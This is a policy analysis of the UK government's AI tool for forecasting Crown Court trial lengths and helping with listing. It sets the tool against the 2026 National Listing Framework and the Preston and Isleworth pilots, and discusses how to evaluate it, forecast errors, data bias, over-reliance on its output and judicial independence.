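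Local practices varied a good deal. Courts used words such as "floater" and "backer" for trials without a guaranteed courtroom, but the Judiciary of England and Wales admits that their meanings came to vary from place to place. Courts may no longer use either word, but the inconsistent meanings in old records would cause problems for software trained on data from several courts. Lammy told the Commons in March that many victims saw the variation in local practices as a "postcode lottery", according to Westminster Brief's *National Listing Framework* (2026). The Criminal Bar Association complained in its *Consultation Criminal Courts Listing CBA Response* (2026) that some listing officers were slow to reply and that local protocols on video links were sometimes inconsistent.

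### Recommendation 92 and the missing weights

In recommendation 92, Leveson asked for consistent terminology and principles, and for a definitive list of weighted factors that could become a digital tool. Lammy told the UK Parliament in February that the government supported the recommendation. In July the Judiciary of England and Wales presented the new framework as its response. The framework includes the terminology, the principles and most of the factors, but hardly any of the weights.

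Its main principle is that courts must set priority by the effect of delay on the people involved and on the fairness of the proceedings, which the Judiciary of England and Wales calls "the human impact of delay". The judge must consider six primary factors:

- how serious the offence is
- whether a defendant is in custody
- whether a victim, witness or defendant is a child, is otherwise vulnerable or needs special arrangements
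- how far delay would harm anyone's safety, wellbeing or recovery
- how far delay would damage the evidence
- any other circumstance that would make delay worse for people

Secondary factors include advance notice of trial dates, the availability of judges and barristers, and efficient use of courtrooms. When considerations conflict, the court should normally favour the one that would most limit the harm from delay.

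The sixth factor leaves the list open. The rules rank primary factors above secondary ones but give no other weighting, so they do not supply the number a scoring program would need to compare a defendant's time in custody with a child witness's wait.

The judges did not explain in their response why they left out the weights, but there is a good argument for leaving them out. Suppose a points system gave three points to every case with a child witness. A case in which a 17-year-old saw a fight from a bus would get as many points as one in which a six-year-old has to describe an assault by a relative, although another year's delay would probably do far more damage in the second case. *Guidance for Practitioners* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) asks lawyers to explain the actual effect of delay on a witness instead of relying on labels, and software that receives only a ticked box marked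 "child witness" would not have that explanation.

The counterargument is that unweighted factors leave each judge a lot of freedom, and inconsistency between courts was the main reason for writing national rules. Victims and defendants could also check a published points system more easily than a judge's overall impression.

The ranking of the factors also limits what the tool should aim for. The Ministry of Justice promotes the tool partly as a way to make better use of courtrooms, which is only a secondary factor. A list that kept every courtroom busy by repeatedly postponing a vulnerable witness's trial would serve that aim but break the judges' main principle.

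### The seven Priority Tiers

Priority Tiers are the closest thing in the framework to weights. A judge assigns each Crown Court trial case to one of seven tiers, normally at the plea hearing. The last column of the table is an assessment and not part of the rules.

| Tier | Cases | Usual date | Could software identify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any case involving a death, or in which someone is so vulnerable that delay would have an exceptional impact | Fixed | Deaths, usually from the charge; exceptional impact, no |
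| 2 | Cases with at least one of the six features listed below | Fixed | Some of them |
| 3 | Other cases that need lay witnesses (members of the public, as opposed to police or experts) | Flexible | Only after someone has ruled out Tier 2 |
| 4 | Cases that rest mainly on police, investigator or documentary evidence, or otherwise suit a shorter trial | Flexible | Often, from the witness list |
| 5 | Cases allocated to a High Court judge | Fixed | Yes, from the allocation |
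| 6 | Cases on the Terrorism Cases List | Fixed | Yes, from the allocation |
| 7 | Cases on the Economic Crime List | Fixed | Yes, from the allocation |

A case belongs in Tier 2 if any of these applies:

- the evidence depends on what lay witnesses remember
- there is a serious risk that delay will damage the evidence
- delay is likely to affect a defendant's or witness's ability to take part
- a witness will probably have to travel from abroad
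- the two sides are likely to dispute significant expert evidence
- the trial estimate is over five days

Software could easily find the long estimates and the overseas witnesses if lawyers entered them in a standard form. The other features need some judgement.

If a case fits several tiers, the highest one normally applies, but cases in Tiers 5 to 7 stay there whatever their other features. The tier numbers are therefore not a simple ranking. A program that sorted cases by number would put a murder trial heard by a High Court judge (Tier 5) behind a drugs case based on police evidence (Tier 4).

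The border between Tiers 2 and 3 is unclear. Read literally, Tier 2 covers almost every case with a lay eyewitness, because eyewitnesses depend on memory. But the Practice Direction also describes Tier 2 cases as those in which delay would have a material adverse impact, and Tier 3 cases as lay witness cases in which delay would do less harm. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Guidance on Listing Decisions at the Plea and Trial Preparation Hearing* (2026) favours the literal reading, and tells judges that one feature is enough and that they should not treat the features as examples of a general test of harm. Two judges could reasonably put the same burglary in different tiers, and software trained on their decisions would learn that inconsistency.

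Sackman said the framework would prioritise rape cases, according to New Law Journal's *New national approach to listing set for October* (2026). It does so only up to a point. Sexual offence cases will ordinarily be in Tier 2, which normally brings a Fixed Date, but a six-day trial about forged invoices will ordinarily be in the same tier. A judge may put a rape case in Tier 1 only if it involves a death or if delay would have an exceptional impact, and may choose Tier 3 or 4 if the evidence is mainly digital or if delay is unlikely to do material harm to any witness.

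The judge must consider whether the defendant is in custody, but this does not decide the tier or the kind of date. The court must still try to hold the trial within the custody time limit. A simple computer program can check trial dates against those limits without AI.

### Fixed and Flexible Dates

The Practice Direction puts no number on the "high level of confidence" a court needs for a Fixed Date or the "reasonable expectation" it needs for a Flexible Date. If the tool gave an 85% chance that a room would be free, a judge would still have to decide whether that was high enough. At a plea hearing sixteen months before the trial, the court does not yet know about most of the cases that might overrun into that week, so any forecast should be vague.

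Each court centre chooses one of two forms of Flexible Date. The court can name a day and expect to start the trial then or within a day or two, always in the same week. Or it can name a period of up to a week and start the trial at any point in that period. Either way, the court should, if practicable, name the exact starting day at least two weeks before the period begins.

Judges may depart from the usual link between tier and date in the interests of justice, for example to hold a trial much sooner. A Tier 2 case might get a Flexible Date in June if the first available Fixed Date is in November. Software could help by showing the judge both options at the plea hearing.

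A trial with a Fixed Date can still move between courtrooms. The Daily List has to show whether the trial "may be heard in another courtroom", so courts can share trials between rooms and decide late which room to use for each.

### Who may decide what

| Decision | Who makes it | What software could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Priority Tier | Judge | Forecast length, overseas witnesses |
| Fixed or Flexible Date | Judge | Dates on which a room is likely to be free |
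| Moving one listed trial to make room for another | Judge, after considering both cases | The realistic alternatives for each |
| Changing a trial date | Judge at a hearing, or the listing officer if both sides agree and the Resident Judge's limits allow it | Days when everyone is free |
| New date for a trial the court ran out of time to hear | Judge at a hearing | Days when everyone is free |
| Transferring a Tier 3 or 4 trial within the same circuit | Listing staff, except for the gravest offences | Spare courtrooms nearby |
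| Transferring a Tier 1 or 2 trial within the same circuit | Resident Judges of both courts approve it, and listing staff arrange it | Spare courtrooms nearby |
| Telling witnesses to attend, or standing them down | Prosecutor | The chance that the trial will go ahead |

A case in a higher tier does not automatically displace one that already has a date. The judge has to compare how delay would affect each case. A program that always moved Tier 3 trials to make room for Tier 1 trials would break this rule, even if most judges would have made the same choice.

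The rules also prevent the kind of automatic rebooking that the Ministry of Justice praises in hospitals. If a Crown Court runs out of time to start a trial, the case has to go back before a judge, who considers whether to give it more priority. Software could list possible dates for that hearing, but it could not pick one.

The Judiciary of England and Wales forbids listing officers to guess missing tiers, so a tool that filled them in by itself would be breaking the rule that binds the officers. Listing officers may use management information to find cases and patterns that need attention, but it "must not be used to override a judicial decision". The guidance does not mention the listing tool, though a computer forecast would presumably come under the same rule.

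Judges can delegate some listing work to HMCTS staff and legal advisers but remain responsible for it. The Practice Direction contains no similar power to delegate to software, and the judiciary's overview of the framework rules out reducing judges' decisions to an "administrative or automated process". There is still a lot of room for a tool that supplies information, because under the same guidance listing officers should give judges neutral facts and realistic options.

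### The burglary trial under the new rules

Suppose the man accused of burgling the shop is on bail and pleads not guilty on 10 November 2026. The prosecution's witnesses are a shop worker and several police officers, and the lawyers estimate that the trial will last five days. The judge decides that delay would do little harm to the shop worker's evidence, because a camera recorded most of what happened, and puts the case in Tier 3. It gets a Flexible Date in the week of 13 March 2028.

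If the tool predicts seven days, the judge has a reason to question the lawyers' estimate, as the guidance recommends where appropriate. The judge can ask how long each witness will take and may require separate estimates for each side's questioning. If the answers support seven days, the estimate exceeds the five-day limit, so the case moves to Tier 2 and would normally get a Fixed Date. Listing staff can then no longer transfer it to another court unless both Resident Judges approve.

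A forecast that ministers describe as planning information can therefore change a case's priority once a judge accepts it. Errors matter most for trials of about five days. Predicting ten days for an eight-day trial wastes two days of court time, but predicting six for a five-day trial may also give the case a priority it shouldn't have.

Judges could also come to rely too much on the forecast. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *National Listing Framework (Guidance No. 2)* asks Resident Judges to look for recurring errors in estimates, but says the purpose is not to impose standard estimates on categories of case. Judges who accepted the tool's figure for every burglary without asking about the witnesses would come close to imposing a standard estimate.

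In this example the judge keeps the estimate at five days. The trial appears on the Advance List on 14 February 2028, and the lawyers have about a week to report problems before the Case Progression Meeting.

Court staff run that meeting in the week of 21 February. The Crown Prosecution Service and the Witness Care Unit, which keeps in touch with prosecution witnesses, must take part. *Case Progression Meetings* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) says that if they cannot attend, they should report on every case in writing beforehand. The defence need not attend, but the court must give it a way to send information and must consider what it sends.

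If a fingerprint report is late, the staff should ask whether it can realistically arrive in time, not just mark the case "not ready". If nobody has heard from the defence, they should chase the solicitor, because there may still be a problem. A tool could list overdue documents and missing replies before the meeting, and would probably save the most time at courts with long lists. Only a judge can settle a dispute about readiness or take the trial out of the list.

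The prosecutor then decides whether to tell the shop worker to come to court. A wasted journey is bad for the witness, but standing the witness down can be worse if the trial goes ahead. A forecast that the trial had a 30% chance of starting would help the prosecutor decide, but it would not be enough on its own. A prosecutor who stands a witness down should record the reasons.

The listing officer has also scheduled a short drugs trial for the same courtroom. The rules allow this if the court considers how likely each case is to collapse and how a delay would affect the people in the case that has to wait. A forecasting tool could estimate that likelihood. The court must tell the parties that their cases are sharing a courtroom, decide in advance where possible which trial will go first, and keep unnecessary attendance to a minimum. If the tool gives the burglary a 90% chance of ending in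 a guilty plea, the officer can use that in planning but should not treat the plea as certain without clear and reliable information.

On 28 February the court publishes the Firm List, which gives the burglary a starting day of Monday 13 March. The Daily List then shows the courtroom. If an earlier trial overruns and the court cannot reach the burglary that week, the case goes back to a judge, and the extra delay counts towards a higher priority. A tool that kept using the tier from November 2026 would not take that delay into account.

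### Records the tool would depend on

Under the guidance for listing officers, courts should be able to identify each case's tier, kind of date, trial estimate, custody position and readiness. They should also have a record of the trial's outcome, the reason for any failure, and any decision to relist or transfer the case. HMCTS would need most of these records to train a forecasting model or check its results.

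The list leaves out how many days the trial took, although digital records of hearing times exist elsewhere. However, Resident Judges' suggested indicators include the accuracy of trial estimates. If courts measure that accuracy consistently, HMCTS will then have a standard to compare the tool's forecasts against.

Records of judges' reasoning will be less detailed. The guidance states that it is helpful for a judge to identify the main factor behind a tier, but does not require reasons in every case. Software might process thousands of Tier 2 decisions with no record of whether each was based on a frightened witness or a six-day estimate.

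Records of Case Progression Meetings should show what staff knew about a case and who decided what. A developer could also use them to tell false warnings from correct ones that staff acted on.

A judge considers an existing case's tier when the case next comes to a hearing. Courts do not have to go back and give every existing case a tier, so many may have none for months. If the Senior Presiding Judge orders lawyers to supply structured listing information, staff can check it at the weekly meeting.

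Each Crown Court centre must also write a Court Listing Plan, which sets out how it divides its capacity between tiers and which form of Flexible Date it uses. *Guidance Note No. 3 Presiding Judges* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) gives the centres six months from 1 October 2026 to submit drafts and nine months to publish final versions. A national tool would have to allow for these local differences, and HMCTS may not know some of them until the summer of 2027.

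## The pilots and what followed, February to December 2026

Officials have named only two courts, Preston and Isleworth, as pilot sites for the listing tool. Neither ministers nor HMCTS seem to have said whether listing officers there were using the tool's forecasts to book real trials.

### February and March: two courts and a demonstration

*Strategic engagement group meeting chairs summary March 2026* (2026), a government summary of a meeting about court programmes, gives the clearest description of the software. According to the summary, a Listing Improvement Programme began in late autumn 2025, a few months before Leveson published Part 2. Its software work consists of new scheduling and listing functions for Common Platform and "a machine learning tool to predict trial duration and identify risk ...".

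Machine learning implies a model that learns from past trials, so the tool probably does more than apply fixed rules, but it is unclear whether it reads the case papers. The "risk factors" are presumably signs that a trial will overrun or fail. In the summary, the forecasting tool is also separate from the software staff would use to schedule cases, so it would not replace a paper diary on its own.

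By March, "pilot engagement" was under way with the two courts, a weaker phrase than Lammy's statement in February that pilots had begun. The phrase could mean that listing officers consulted the tool every day, or that developers were visiting to show them a prototype.

Sackman had tried a working version of the tool. The Law Gazette quotes her as saying "I have had a play around on the tool" and that it could be "game changing". She was speaking in the same week as Lammy's announcement, and Canadian Lawyer's *UK’s new judicial national listing framework to utilize artificial intelligence* had picked up the remarks by 2 March. Her enthusiasm is weak evidence that the tool works, because a demonstration can look impressive even if the forecasts are wrong, and nobody can check a forecast until the trial has happened. Baroness Carr was more careful at the same conference, and spoke of what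 new tools could do "if successful".

On 9 March Sackman told Parliament how HMCTS would judge the pilot. It would look at:

- whether listing takes less administrative effort
- whether listing becomes more timely and consistent
- the effect on the accuracy of listing, and on work that staff have to redo
- the effect on the use of court capacity

HMCTS would also ask judges and staff whether they found the tool usable and had confidence in it. These criteria are sensible for an office system, but a court could meet the first two without hearing any more trials, and none directly measures how long victims and defendants wait. Sackman gave no starting figures, targets or deadline.

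She expected to publish something only if HMCTS decided to go further, in which case HMCTS would design an evaluation to the standards of Government Social Research, the civil service's research profession. Her answer did not commit HMCTS to explaining its decision if it dropped the tool after the pilot.

In another answer that day, Sackman wrote that the ministry had published no single estimate of the cost of AI across HMCTS, and that any wider use would need an approved business case, including proof that it was affordable. The rollout Lammy had promised "as soon as possible" therefore depended on a spending decision as well as a successful pilot.

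A third answer refers to lessons from pilots "in courts such as Preston and Isleworth", so there may be other sites, but Sackman did not name any. Lammy added little when he answered questions in the Commons on 17 March. In the exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, he said the government was piloting "new digital and AI-enabled tools to support listing".

### June: a tool that judges were "planning to use"

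In its next announcement, the 9 June press release *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, the government wrote that judges were "already planning to use a new AI tool" to find trial-ready cases and group similar hearings. This was harder to reconcile with a pilot that had been running since February. The press release does not mention J-AI, Preston or Isleworth.

This was probably the same project. In February, Lammy had promised an AI listing assistant for judges, and the June tool was also meant to help judges list trials. Finding trial-ready cases is similar to predicting which trials will fail, since a case with few risk factors is probably ready. The Ministry of Justice's September report on its AI work had only one entry on listing.

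However, Lammy had not said the tool would group similar hearings, and that function might belong to the Common Platform software instead. The press release most likely described what HMCTS wanted the listing tool to do next. If so, two courts were trialling forecasts by June, but judges had not yet started using AI to pick out ready cases or group them.

At London Tech Week that day, Lammy also announced "AI legal assistants", which are separate from the listing assistant despite the similar name. They would help legal professionals with routine casework, including research and case analysis. None was in use in June, and the government planned to develop them with legal experts and AI companies and try them in "highly controlled environments" before any use in the Crown Court.

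The press coverage slightly blurred the difference. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) includes listing among the tasks for the assistants, which it describes as "yet to be developed". Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* and the Law Gazette treat the assistants and the judges' tool as separate, and the press release supports this. A reader who mistook the assistants for the listing tool would wrongly conclude that HMCTS had built nothing by June.

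### July to September: still at the pilot stage

On 17 July the senior judges published their response to Leveson. An annex on their joint work with other agencies lists the National Listing Framework as "achieved". The work it lists as "ongoing" includes looking with HMCTS at how AI might help judges and their listing officers decide when to hear cases. The judges were also reviewing the courts' existing digital listing tools to standardise them, and HMCTS was rewriting its listing manual for staff.

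A pilot is one way of exploring, so this does not contradict Lammy. But it suggests that five months after the announcement, the judges had not committed to adopting the tool. The annex does not mention Preston or Isleworth either.

Sackman spoke about AI in the courts again on 15 September, at a City of London Law Society conference. She gave transcription and case summaries for judges as examples, according to *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026). Rose's report does not mention the listing tool, but the audience were commercial lawyers, few of whom have much to do with Crown Court trials.

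The latest official account of the tool's progress is the AI Action Plan Explorer from the Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit, accurate as of 24 September. The ministry said the listing work was at the pilot stage in "selected sites within the Crime jurisdiction", but did not name the sites or report any findings from them.

The ministry wrote more about other pilots than about the listing assistant. For Fred, a chatbot for people on probation, it named the three pilot areas and quoted a user. For a tool that sorts financial transactions in investigations by the Office of the Public Guardian, it listed what staff were measuring, including accuracy and time saved compared with manual work. An AI transcription tool for judges also progressed faster than the listing assistant. The ministry was still testing it in the immigration and asylum tribunals in June and had introduced it throughout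 the Immigration and Asylum Chamber by September.

A judge can check an AI transcript on the day of the hearing, but it can take more than a year to find out whether a forecast of a trial's length was right. The slower progress on listing therefore does not mean that the pilot was going badly.

### October: a new minister and the reply to Leveson

Lammy was still Justice Secretary when he spoke in June. By 4 October Alex Norris had replaced him, and Sackman remained courts minister. That day Norris announced that the government would drop its plan for more judge-only trials, having "heard the strength of feeling" about it. Judges will still be able to try complex fraud and financial cases alone if Parliament passes the Bill.

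The change of plan makes forecasting slightly easier, because most future Crown Court trials will still have juries, like the past trials used to train a forecasting model. In the same Ministry of Justice press release, Sackman gave "using AI to support the listing of cases" as her first example of steps that could make courts faster. She said the forthcoming response to Leveson would set out what the government was doing.

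A few days later, on 9 October, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It described its approach as "cautious but positive" and promised strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement guides senior judges in their work with HMCTS and the ministry on pilots, so it should apply to the listing tool.

The government responded to Leveson's 180 recommendations on 12 October. It accepted, or accepted in principle, what the Ministry of Justice called the "overwhelming majority" of them. The ministry's press release announces £17.4 million for defendants' first hearings by video from police stations and up to £5 million for case coordinators, but does not mention the listing tool. *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the government accepted several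 recommendations on AI, including ones on making systems easier for staff to use, processing police evidence, improving prosecutors' decisions, and translation and transcription.

The full response covers every recommendation, including 94 and 95 on scheduling technology, but neither the press release nor Hilborne's report gives the government's answers to those two. In February, Lammy told Parliament that the government supported Leveson's recommendation 92, on the national framework, and agreed with recommendation 109, on case coordinators. On 94 and 95, he said only that the government was exploring the idea and had begun pilots.

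The government could accept recommendations 94 and 95 without funding a national rollout of the listing tool, which also needs a business case. According to Hilborne, the government accepted in principle that it should share the cost of training duty solicitors, for example, but left the decision to the next spending review.

As of early December 2026, neither HMCTS nor the ministry appears to have published results from Preston or Isleworth, a formal evaluation, the name of a third pilot court or a date for national rollout.

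### What a fair test would compare

The forecasts are fairly easy to test. On the day a judge sets a trial date, HMCTS could save the tool's forecast, the lawyers' estimate and the average length of past trials for the same offence. After the trial, HMCTS could check which was closest. If the average does as well as the tool, courts could get the same benefit from a spreadsheet. The judge and lawyers should not see the tool's forecast before the trial ends, since they might make it come true by holding the trial to that length.

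An average Crown Court centre has about 170 trials a year that go ahead on the day, so two such courts would provide about 340 comparisons. If the tool reduced the average error by a fifth of a day, and its advantage over the lawyers varied by about a day from trial to trial, that would be enough to show that the improvement was not luck.

The long wait for trials is a bigger obstacle. At the October 2024 average of 495 days, a trial whose plea hearing was on 1 March 2026 would start in July 2027. By December 2026, HMCTS could have checked forecasts only for trials already scheduled or those that started unusually soon. It could also try the tool on old cases, provided it hid everything the court learned after setting the date.

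It is much harder to show that the tool makes a court work better. An average centre lists about 390 trials a year, so two list about 390 in six months. If a quarter of those are normally ineffective, chance alone could easily move the rate by six percentage points from one half-year to the next. A fall from 25% to 20% at the two pilot courts would therefore not be enough to show that the tool helped. Comparing the full year before the tool arrived with the full year after would narrow that margin to about four points.

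Other courts might have improved over the same period, so a fair test also needs a comparison group. If the rate fell from 25% to 20% in courts with the tool and from 25% to 22% in similar courts without it, the best estimate of the tool's effect would be two percentage points rather than five. HMCTS would need about 6,500 trials in each group, or a year's work for 17 average courts, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size. Two pilot courts can show whether staff find the tool useful and whether its forecasts are accurate, but are far too few to measure a modest effect on failed trials.

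A comparison group is especially important because so much else changed in 2026. Isleworth was running fully remote sentencing courts by May, according to HMCTS's *Criminal courts building on progress rising to the challenge* (2026). In July the senior judges issued guidance encouraging more video hearings. In September the Ministry of Justice's *Specialist rape courts rolled out across the country* (2026) announced that rape cases would take priority in new specialist courts across England and Wales.

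| Change in 2026 | Courts affected | What it could do to the figures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No cap on sitting days, from April | All | Fewer trials fail for lack of court time, but more may fail for lack of a barrister |
| Blitz courts at the Old Bailey, due from April | London | Cases and lawyers move away from Isleworth's ordinary list |
| Remote sentencing, by May | Isleworth and a few others | Courtrooms become free for trials |
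| Video hearing guidance, July | All | Fewer hearings wait for a prison van |
| Specialist rape courts, September | Across England and Wales | Rape trials come forward and some other trials wait longer |
| National listing rules, October | All | Courts remove doubtful trials from the list earlier |
| Case coordinators, funding announced in October | All, once in post | Staff solve problems before the trial date |

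Court capacity was already growing before the cap ended, and HMCTS counted a record 110,647 Crown Court sitting days in 2025/26. If Isleworth completes more cases in 2026 than in 2025, extra sitting days could easily be the reason, rather than the listing assistant.

The October rules could make the statistics look better even if no more trials go ahead. Suppose a court lists 100 trials, of which 44 are effective, 31 crack and 25 are ineffective. Under the new rules, staff review the list three weeks beforehand, and a judge takes out ten trials that are clearly not ready. The court now has 90 listed trials and 15 ineffective ones, so its ineffective rate falls from 25% to 17%. Its effective rate rises from 44% to 49%, although the same 44 trials took place. A fair test would also count the ten vacated trials and check whether the court found other cases for the days they left free.

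The rules now require lawyers to include the jury's deliberations in their estimates. Some lawyers used to leave them out, so estimates should become more accurate in October even without AI. If HMCTS compared the tool's forecasts with estimates from before then, the tool would look better than it is.

The effects of case coordinators are the hardest to separate from those of the tool, because they do such similar work. A coordinator who chases a late fingerprint report may allow the trial to go ahead whether or not the tool has flagged the report as missing. In February, Lammy described coordinators as specialised staff with delegated judicial powers who would focus on moving cases forward. They follow an earlier pilot and will work in every Crown Court. The £5 million comes to at most £65,000 for each of the 77 centres, perhaps enough for one or two people.

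The tool and the coordinators could also depend on each other. A warning about a late report is useless if nobody has time to chase it, and a coordinator with hundreds of cases needs to know which to deal with first. HMCTS could test this by comparing courts that have both with courts that have only coordinators. It could not make that comparison if every court received the tool at the same time.

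HMCTS could avoid most of these problems by introducing the tool to courts in stages, in random order. Each month it would compare the courts that had the tool with those still waiting. National changes, such as the October rules, would affect both groups. HMCTS could allow for local changes, such as the London Blitz courts, by randomising the order separately within each region.

Case transfers would still distort the comparison somewhat. The ministry says that courts can now send cases digitally to judges anywhere in the country. If a court with the tool finds free days and uses them for trials from a neighbouring court without it, the neighbour's figures improve too, and comparing the two understates the tool's benefit. Courts that regularly exchange cases should therefore get the tool at the same time.

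## Errors, fairness and who is accountable

A staged rollout would show whether the tool helps on average, but it could still harm a few people badly. People in unusual trials, such as a witness who needs an intermediary, are most at risk because a model has few similar cases to learn from. Ministers, HMCTS and the judges have all promised safeguards, but most of these cover AI in the courts generally and very few mention listing.

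### When a forecast is wrong

Suppose the tool predicts four days for an assault trial that takes six, and the judge and lawyers accept the forecast. The next trial in that courtroom depends on a 12-year-old witness. If no other room is free, the court may have to postpone that trial, and the child could wait months for a new date. The lawyers in the child's case never saw the forecast that caused the delay, so they could not have questioned it.

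Good average accuracy can hide errors like this. If one trial in 20 involves an intermediary, and the tool underestimates those trials by two days but predicts all the others perfectly, its average error is a tenth of a day. A Resident Judge might not notice the problem either, because a centre with 170 trials a year would have eight or nine with an intermediary, and some of those would overrun anyway. HMCTS could look at about 660 such trials across the country, so it is much better placed to find the fault.

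The listing rules offer some protection when a trial with a Fixed Date is at risk. The Judiciary of England and Wales requires the court to consider whether it needs a hearing to review the listing. The court should not keep the date if doing so is likely to cause real harm to the people involved. But if an overrun only becomes obvious on Thursday, there is little time to rearrange a trial that starts on Monday.

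Sackman told Parliament on 9 March 2026 that "any work to scale" the tools would include ways to challenge and correct listing errors. This promise does not clearly cover the pilots, although a mistake in a pilot could also cause a witness to lose a trial date if staff book real trials from the forecasts. She added that lessons from the pilots would inform the safeguards for any wider use, so HMCTS had presumably not settled those safeguards by then.

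Sackman did not define a listing error. Defining one is difficult because a single overrun does not prove that a forecast was wrong. HMCTS would have to test many forecasts together, with separate tests for trials involving child witnesses, interpreters or intermediaries.

She linked the promise to HMCTS's Responsible AI Principles, which Baroness Levitt, another justice minister, had described to Parliament in December 2025 as "guardrails". *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (O'Reilly, 2026), an HMCTS blog post, lists all nine principles, which require AI in the courts to be appropriate (lawful, proportionate and fair), safe (reliable, secure and explainable) and controlled (transparent, accountable and contestable). Each principle is one sentence long. The reliability principle requires AI systems to work consistently and safely, but sets no limit on how often a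 forecast may be wrong, or by how much.

### Old habits in the data

The Judiciary of England and Wales admits that courts have sometimes managed similar cases differently only because local practice differed. A model trained on their records could wrongly attribute those differences to the cases themselves.

Suppose a court used to list a burglary trial and a drugs trial for the same room, and always heard the burglary trial first if it was ready. Each trial was ready 80% of the time, independently of the other. The burglary trials would have gone ahead 80% of the time, but the drugs trials only 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), when they were ready and the burglary trial was not. A model trained only on which trials went ahead would predict that drugs trials usually don't go ahead. The listing officer might then keep putting them second, and the new records would appear to confirm the prediction.

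HMCTS could avoid this by training the model to predict whether a trial will be ready, and by counting a drugs trial as ready if the court turned it away. HMCTS would need accurate records of why each trial failed.

Forecasts could also affect some groups differently from others. A homeless defendant may have missed earlier hearings because the letters never arrived, and a model that used attendance records would predict another absence. That forecast helps the defendant if the court responds by asking the solicitor to contact them, but it lengthens their wait if the court instead chooses their trial as the one to postpone when another case needs the courtroom. Nothing published shows that the listing tool uses attendance records.

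Leaving sensitive information out of the model is only a partial solution. The need for an interpreter, for example, is closely linked to nationality. But trials with interpreters take longer, so a model without this information would underestimate their length, and the people who need interpreters would suffer most from the overruns.

HMCTS promises in its principles that AI systems will treat people fairly and impartially. The judges' own guidance on AI, updated in October 2025, expands on the risk of bias in training data (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). Neither HMCTS nor the judges seem to have published a fairness test for the listing tool.

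Such a test would be easier for trial lengths than for case priorities. A court eventually finds out how long a trial took, so HMCTS can check whether the forecasts are worse for some groups, but it can't look up how urgent a case really was. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity, Sargeant (2026) points out that legal data rarely contains a correct answer to check against, and that bias can be hard to tell apart from valid legal reasoning. If rape trials waited longer at one court, for example, the reason might be an unfair habit or a shortage of judges authorised to hear them.

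Listing officers also have habits and blind spots, which are harder to examine. HMCTS can run a model on thousands of old cases and count its errors, but it could hardly ask a listing officer to work through that many. A tool with known biases might therefore be fairer than the present system, provided someone finds and corrects them.

### Accepting a forecast without checking it

Officials mostly answer worries about AI errors by saying that a person will remain in charge. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges' position statement of October 2026 makes judges answerable for anything AI produces for their work and tells them to check and approve it first. Scottish Legal News' *England* adds that AI may not decide the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning or discretion. Choosing a case's priority and date involves discretion,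 so this limit should apply to listing.

At a plea hearing, however, a judge cannot verify that a trial will last seven days. The judge can only check that the tool has the right facts about the case and consider whether its estimate makes sense.

That would be much easier if the tool gave reasons for its estimates. The lawyers have little to discuss if it only displays "seven days", but if it also shows that two defendants and an interpreter account for most of the difference from an average trial, the defence can point out that one defendant has now pleaded guilty. In its principle on explainability, HMCTS promises that people affected by an AI system will be able to understand its outputs, but it has not shown what a listing officer or judge sees on the screen.

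The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) may not help much with forecasts, because its section of examples concerns generative AI. Generative AI writes text or makes images, and its best-known fault in court is inventing cases. A model that predicts trial lengths has different faults, such as estimates that are wrong but plausible. A listing officer would notice an estimate of 400 days, but probably not an estimate of four days for a trial that needs six.

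Sargeant found that policy and judicial guidance treat human checking as the main safeguard in the courts, but no British evaluation in her review had tested whether it works. Researchers have also not tested judges' and lawyers' concerns about over-reliance and loss of skill.

HMCTS could use old cases to test whether listing officers and judges catch the tool's errors. They would write down their own estimates before seeing the tool's forecasts, including 20 that HMCTS knows to be badly wrong. Their checking would be a useful safeguard if they rejected 15 of the 20, but a formality if they rejected only two. The test should also include good forecasts, since staff who reject those too would get no benefit from the tool.

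The results could change as new staff join. An experienced listing officer may spot a bad forecast after years of estimating trials without help, but someone who starts after a national rollout may never learn to do so. O'Reilly accepts that AI may change some jobs at HMCTS and promises training and talks with unions. For listing, the training could include regular practice at estimating trials before seeing the assistant's forecast.

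### Software from the minister's department

A minister cannot tell a judge which trial to hear first, but HMCTS, which is part of the Ministry of Justice, is building software that may suggest which to hear first. Suppose a courtroom has a free week that could hold either a five-day assault trial with a child witness or five one-day trials. A tool that ranked its suggestions by the number of cases completed would put the short trials first, because they would reduce the backlog by five cases instead of one. That ranking would suit a minister under pressure over the backlog without anyone having given a judge an order.

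The judge could still choose the assault trial, but only if the tool displayed it or the listing officer mentioned it. No published source shows the listing tool ranking cases in this way. Favouring short cases is also not always wrong. Under the new rules, a Resident Judge may set aside some capacity for "Short Trial Courts" and hear suitable cases earlier than their tier would suggest. The judge makes that choice openly, whereas a ranking formula could favour short cases in every court without the judges knowing.

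Baroness Carr has insisted that "judicial independence and advice must remain at the core" of the new technology, as Canadian Lawyer reported. In its principle on proportionality, HMCTS similarly commits that AI systems will not make decisions that need human oversight to protect judicial independence. That rules out a tool that sets trial dates by itself, but it does not clearly cover one that only chooses which options a judge sees.

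The judges' new steering group on AI may be a stronger safeguard. Its chair is the lead judge for AI, the post Sir Colin Birss held when he issued the position statement. According to Scottish Legal News, the group will oversee the development, testing and deployment of AI tools, and will examine legal, ethical and security issues before new products or uses go ahead. It also gives people a way to escalate concerns. If the group reviews the listing tool, members could ask how the tool orders its suggestions and object to the formula.

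The listing tool probably falls within the group's remit, because the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary applies the position statement to AI tools "used by or on behalf of the judiciary". But the pilots began more than seven months before the statement. Rose reports that the judges' own AI pilots covered transcription, summaries, redaction and several other tasks, but does not mention listing. The statement requires approved tools to keep their data in the UK and have no web access. Those rules protect confidential information, but they would not reveal a ranking that favoured the government's priorities.

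If the tool ever ranks cases, the senior judges could add another safeguard with little effort by approving the ranking rules and publishing them, along with any later changes, much as each court must publish its Court Listing Plan.

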